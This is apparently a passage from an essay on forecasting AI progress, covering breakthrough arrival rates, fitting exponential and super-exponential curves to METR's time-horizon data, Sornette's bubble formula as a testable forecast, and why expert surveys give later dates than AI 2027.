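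A forecaster could treat major new methods as random arrivals. If methods as important as reasoning models arrive once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, and the forecaster would add a jump or a steeper line to a third of the simulated futures. The chance is 49% if they arrive once every three years and 18% if they arrive once every ten. AI's short history is compatible with all three rates. Genewein and colleagues also report that most gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If so, counting breakthroughs would miss most of the progress.

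Even a perfect forecast of the inputs would not determine the shape of the capability curve. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, it grows 10-billion-fold in ten years. Capability would rise in a straight line over that time if each tenfold increase added the same amount, but it would also grow 10-billion-fold if it were proportional to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues consider either outcome possible, along with anything in between. They add that using AI to do AI research could make growth hyperbolic for a while, and that limits would probably turn the hyperbola into an S-curve long before it reached infinity.

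### Saying in advance what would refute a curve

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that forecasters on both sides name a curve but not the observations that would make them abandon it. If a doubling time turns out to be wrong, they can simply adjust it. As an example of something stricter, Runchey proposes a formula that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. Applied to the time horizon H, it is

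ln H = A + (t_c − t)^m × (B + D cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)),

where t_c is the date of a predicted change of regime and the other letters are constants to be fitted. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the underlying growth rate rises without limit as t_c approaches, although H itself stays finite. If m is 1 and D is 0, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential.

The cosine adds pauses and spurts that come closer together as t_c approaches. In financial crashes, Sornette usually finds ω between 6 and 8. When ω is 7, each cycle lasts 41% as long as the one before, so a 12-month cycle would be followed by a cycle of about five months and then one of about two months.

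A forecast made with this formula fails if m falls outside its range, the oscillations are missing, or t_c passes without a change. Runchey did not fit the formula, because METR's record is too short to determine its seven constants, but promised to drop the hypothesis for time horizons if a competent fit within a year failed either of the first two tests. The third test works only if the forecaster writes down t_c beforehand and doesn't fit a later date once it passes.

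The AI Futures Project has partly met this demand. Its August check found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in AI 2027, and a scenario that may run at any speed is hard to refute. But the project's model also gave probabilities for measurable quantities. After the November speed-up, to which the model had assigned a very low probability, the team said the model had been wrong and began looking for the reason.

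### Picking the best fit or mixing curves

titotal's critique contains a good example of what is at stake in choosing a single curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. On one, every doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. The other is also super-exponential but has no singularity. The difference in fit is negligible, yet by 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first curve and only a few months on the second.

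A forecaster who picks the best-fitting curve has to predict one of these outcomes, and a tiny change in the data can reverse the prediction. If the forecaster instead gives each curve half the weight, the forecast is a 50% chance that the horizon will exceed a year by 2030. A new measurement that is three times as likely on the first curve as on the second raises that chance to 75%. This forecast changes in line with the evidence, and somebody who has to prepare for both outcomes can use it.

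When forecasters mix curves, the average horizon in 2030 is infinite if the first curve has any weight at all, so they have to report probabilities or medians instead. The result also depends on which curves they include. Adding a third curve that levels off at a week, and weighting all three equally, cuts the 50% to 33% without any new data.

A mixture can also leave out switches from one curve to another. In the AI 2027 model, each simulated future followed one of the three paths from start to finish. To represent a chain of curves, a model would need to include some chance of switching. If that chance were 10% at each doubling, about 35% of simulated futures would still be on their original path after ten doublings.

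### Why an expert survey gave later dates

Academics who work on AI have predicted much later dates for advanced AI than the AI 2027 team has. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which the academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. In its November update, the team gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

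Part of this gap comes from the questions. The choice of definition alone moved the survey's median by 69 years. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. The AI 2027 team assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The survey's age matters too, because the academics answered before the first reasoning models came out. By December 2025, combined predictions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 50%, which is much closer to the team's dates. With such different dates and definitions, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects real disagreement about the pace of progress.

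A survey's median also doesn't correspond to any particular curve. If half the respondents expect an explosion by 2030 and half expect a slow climb until 2070, the median can fall in the 2050s, when none of them expects the milestone. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, uncertainty grows so quickly that a median may be of little use for decisions. One person's forecast can cover just as wide a range. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.
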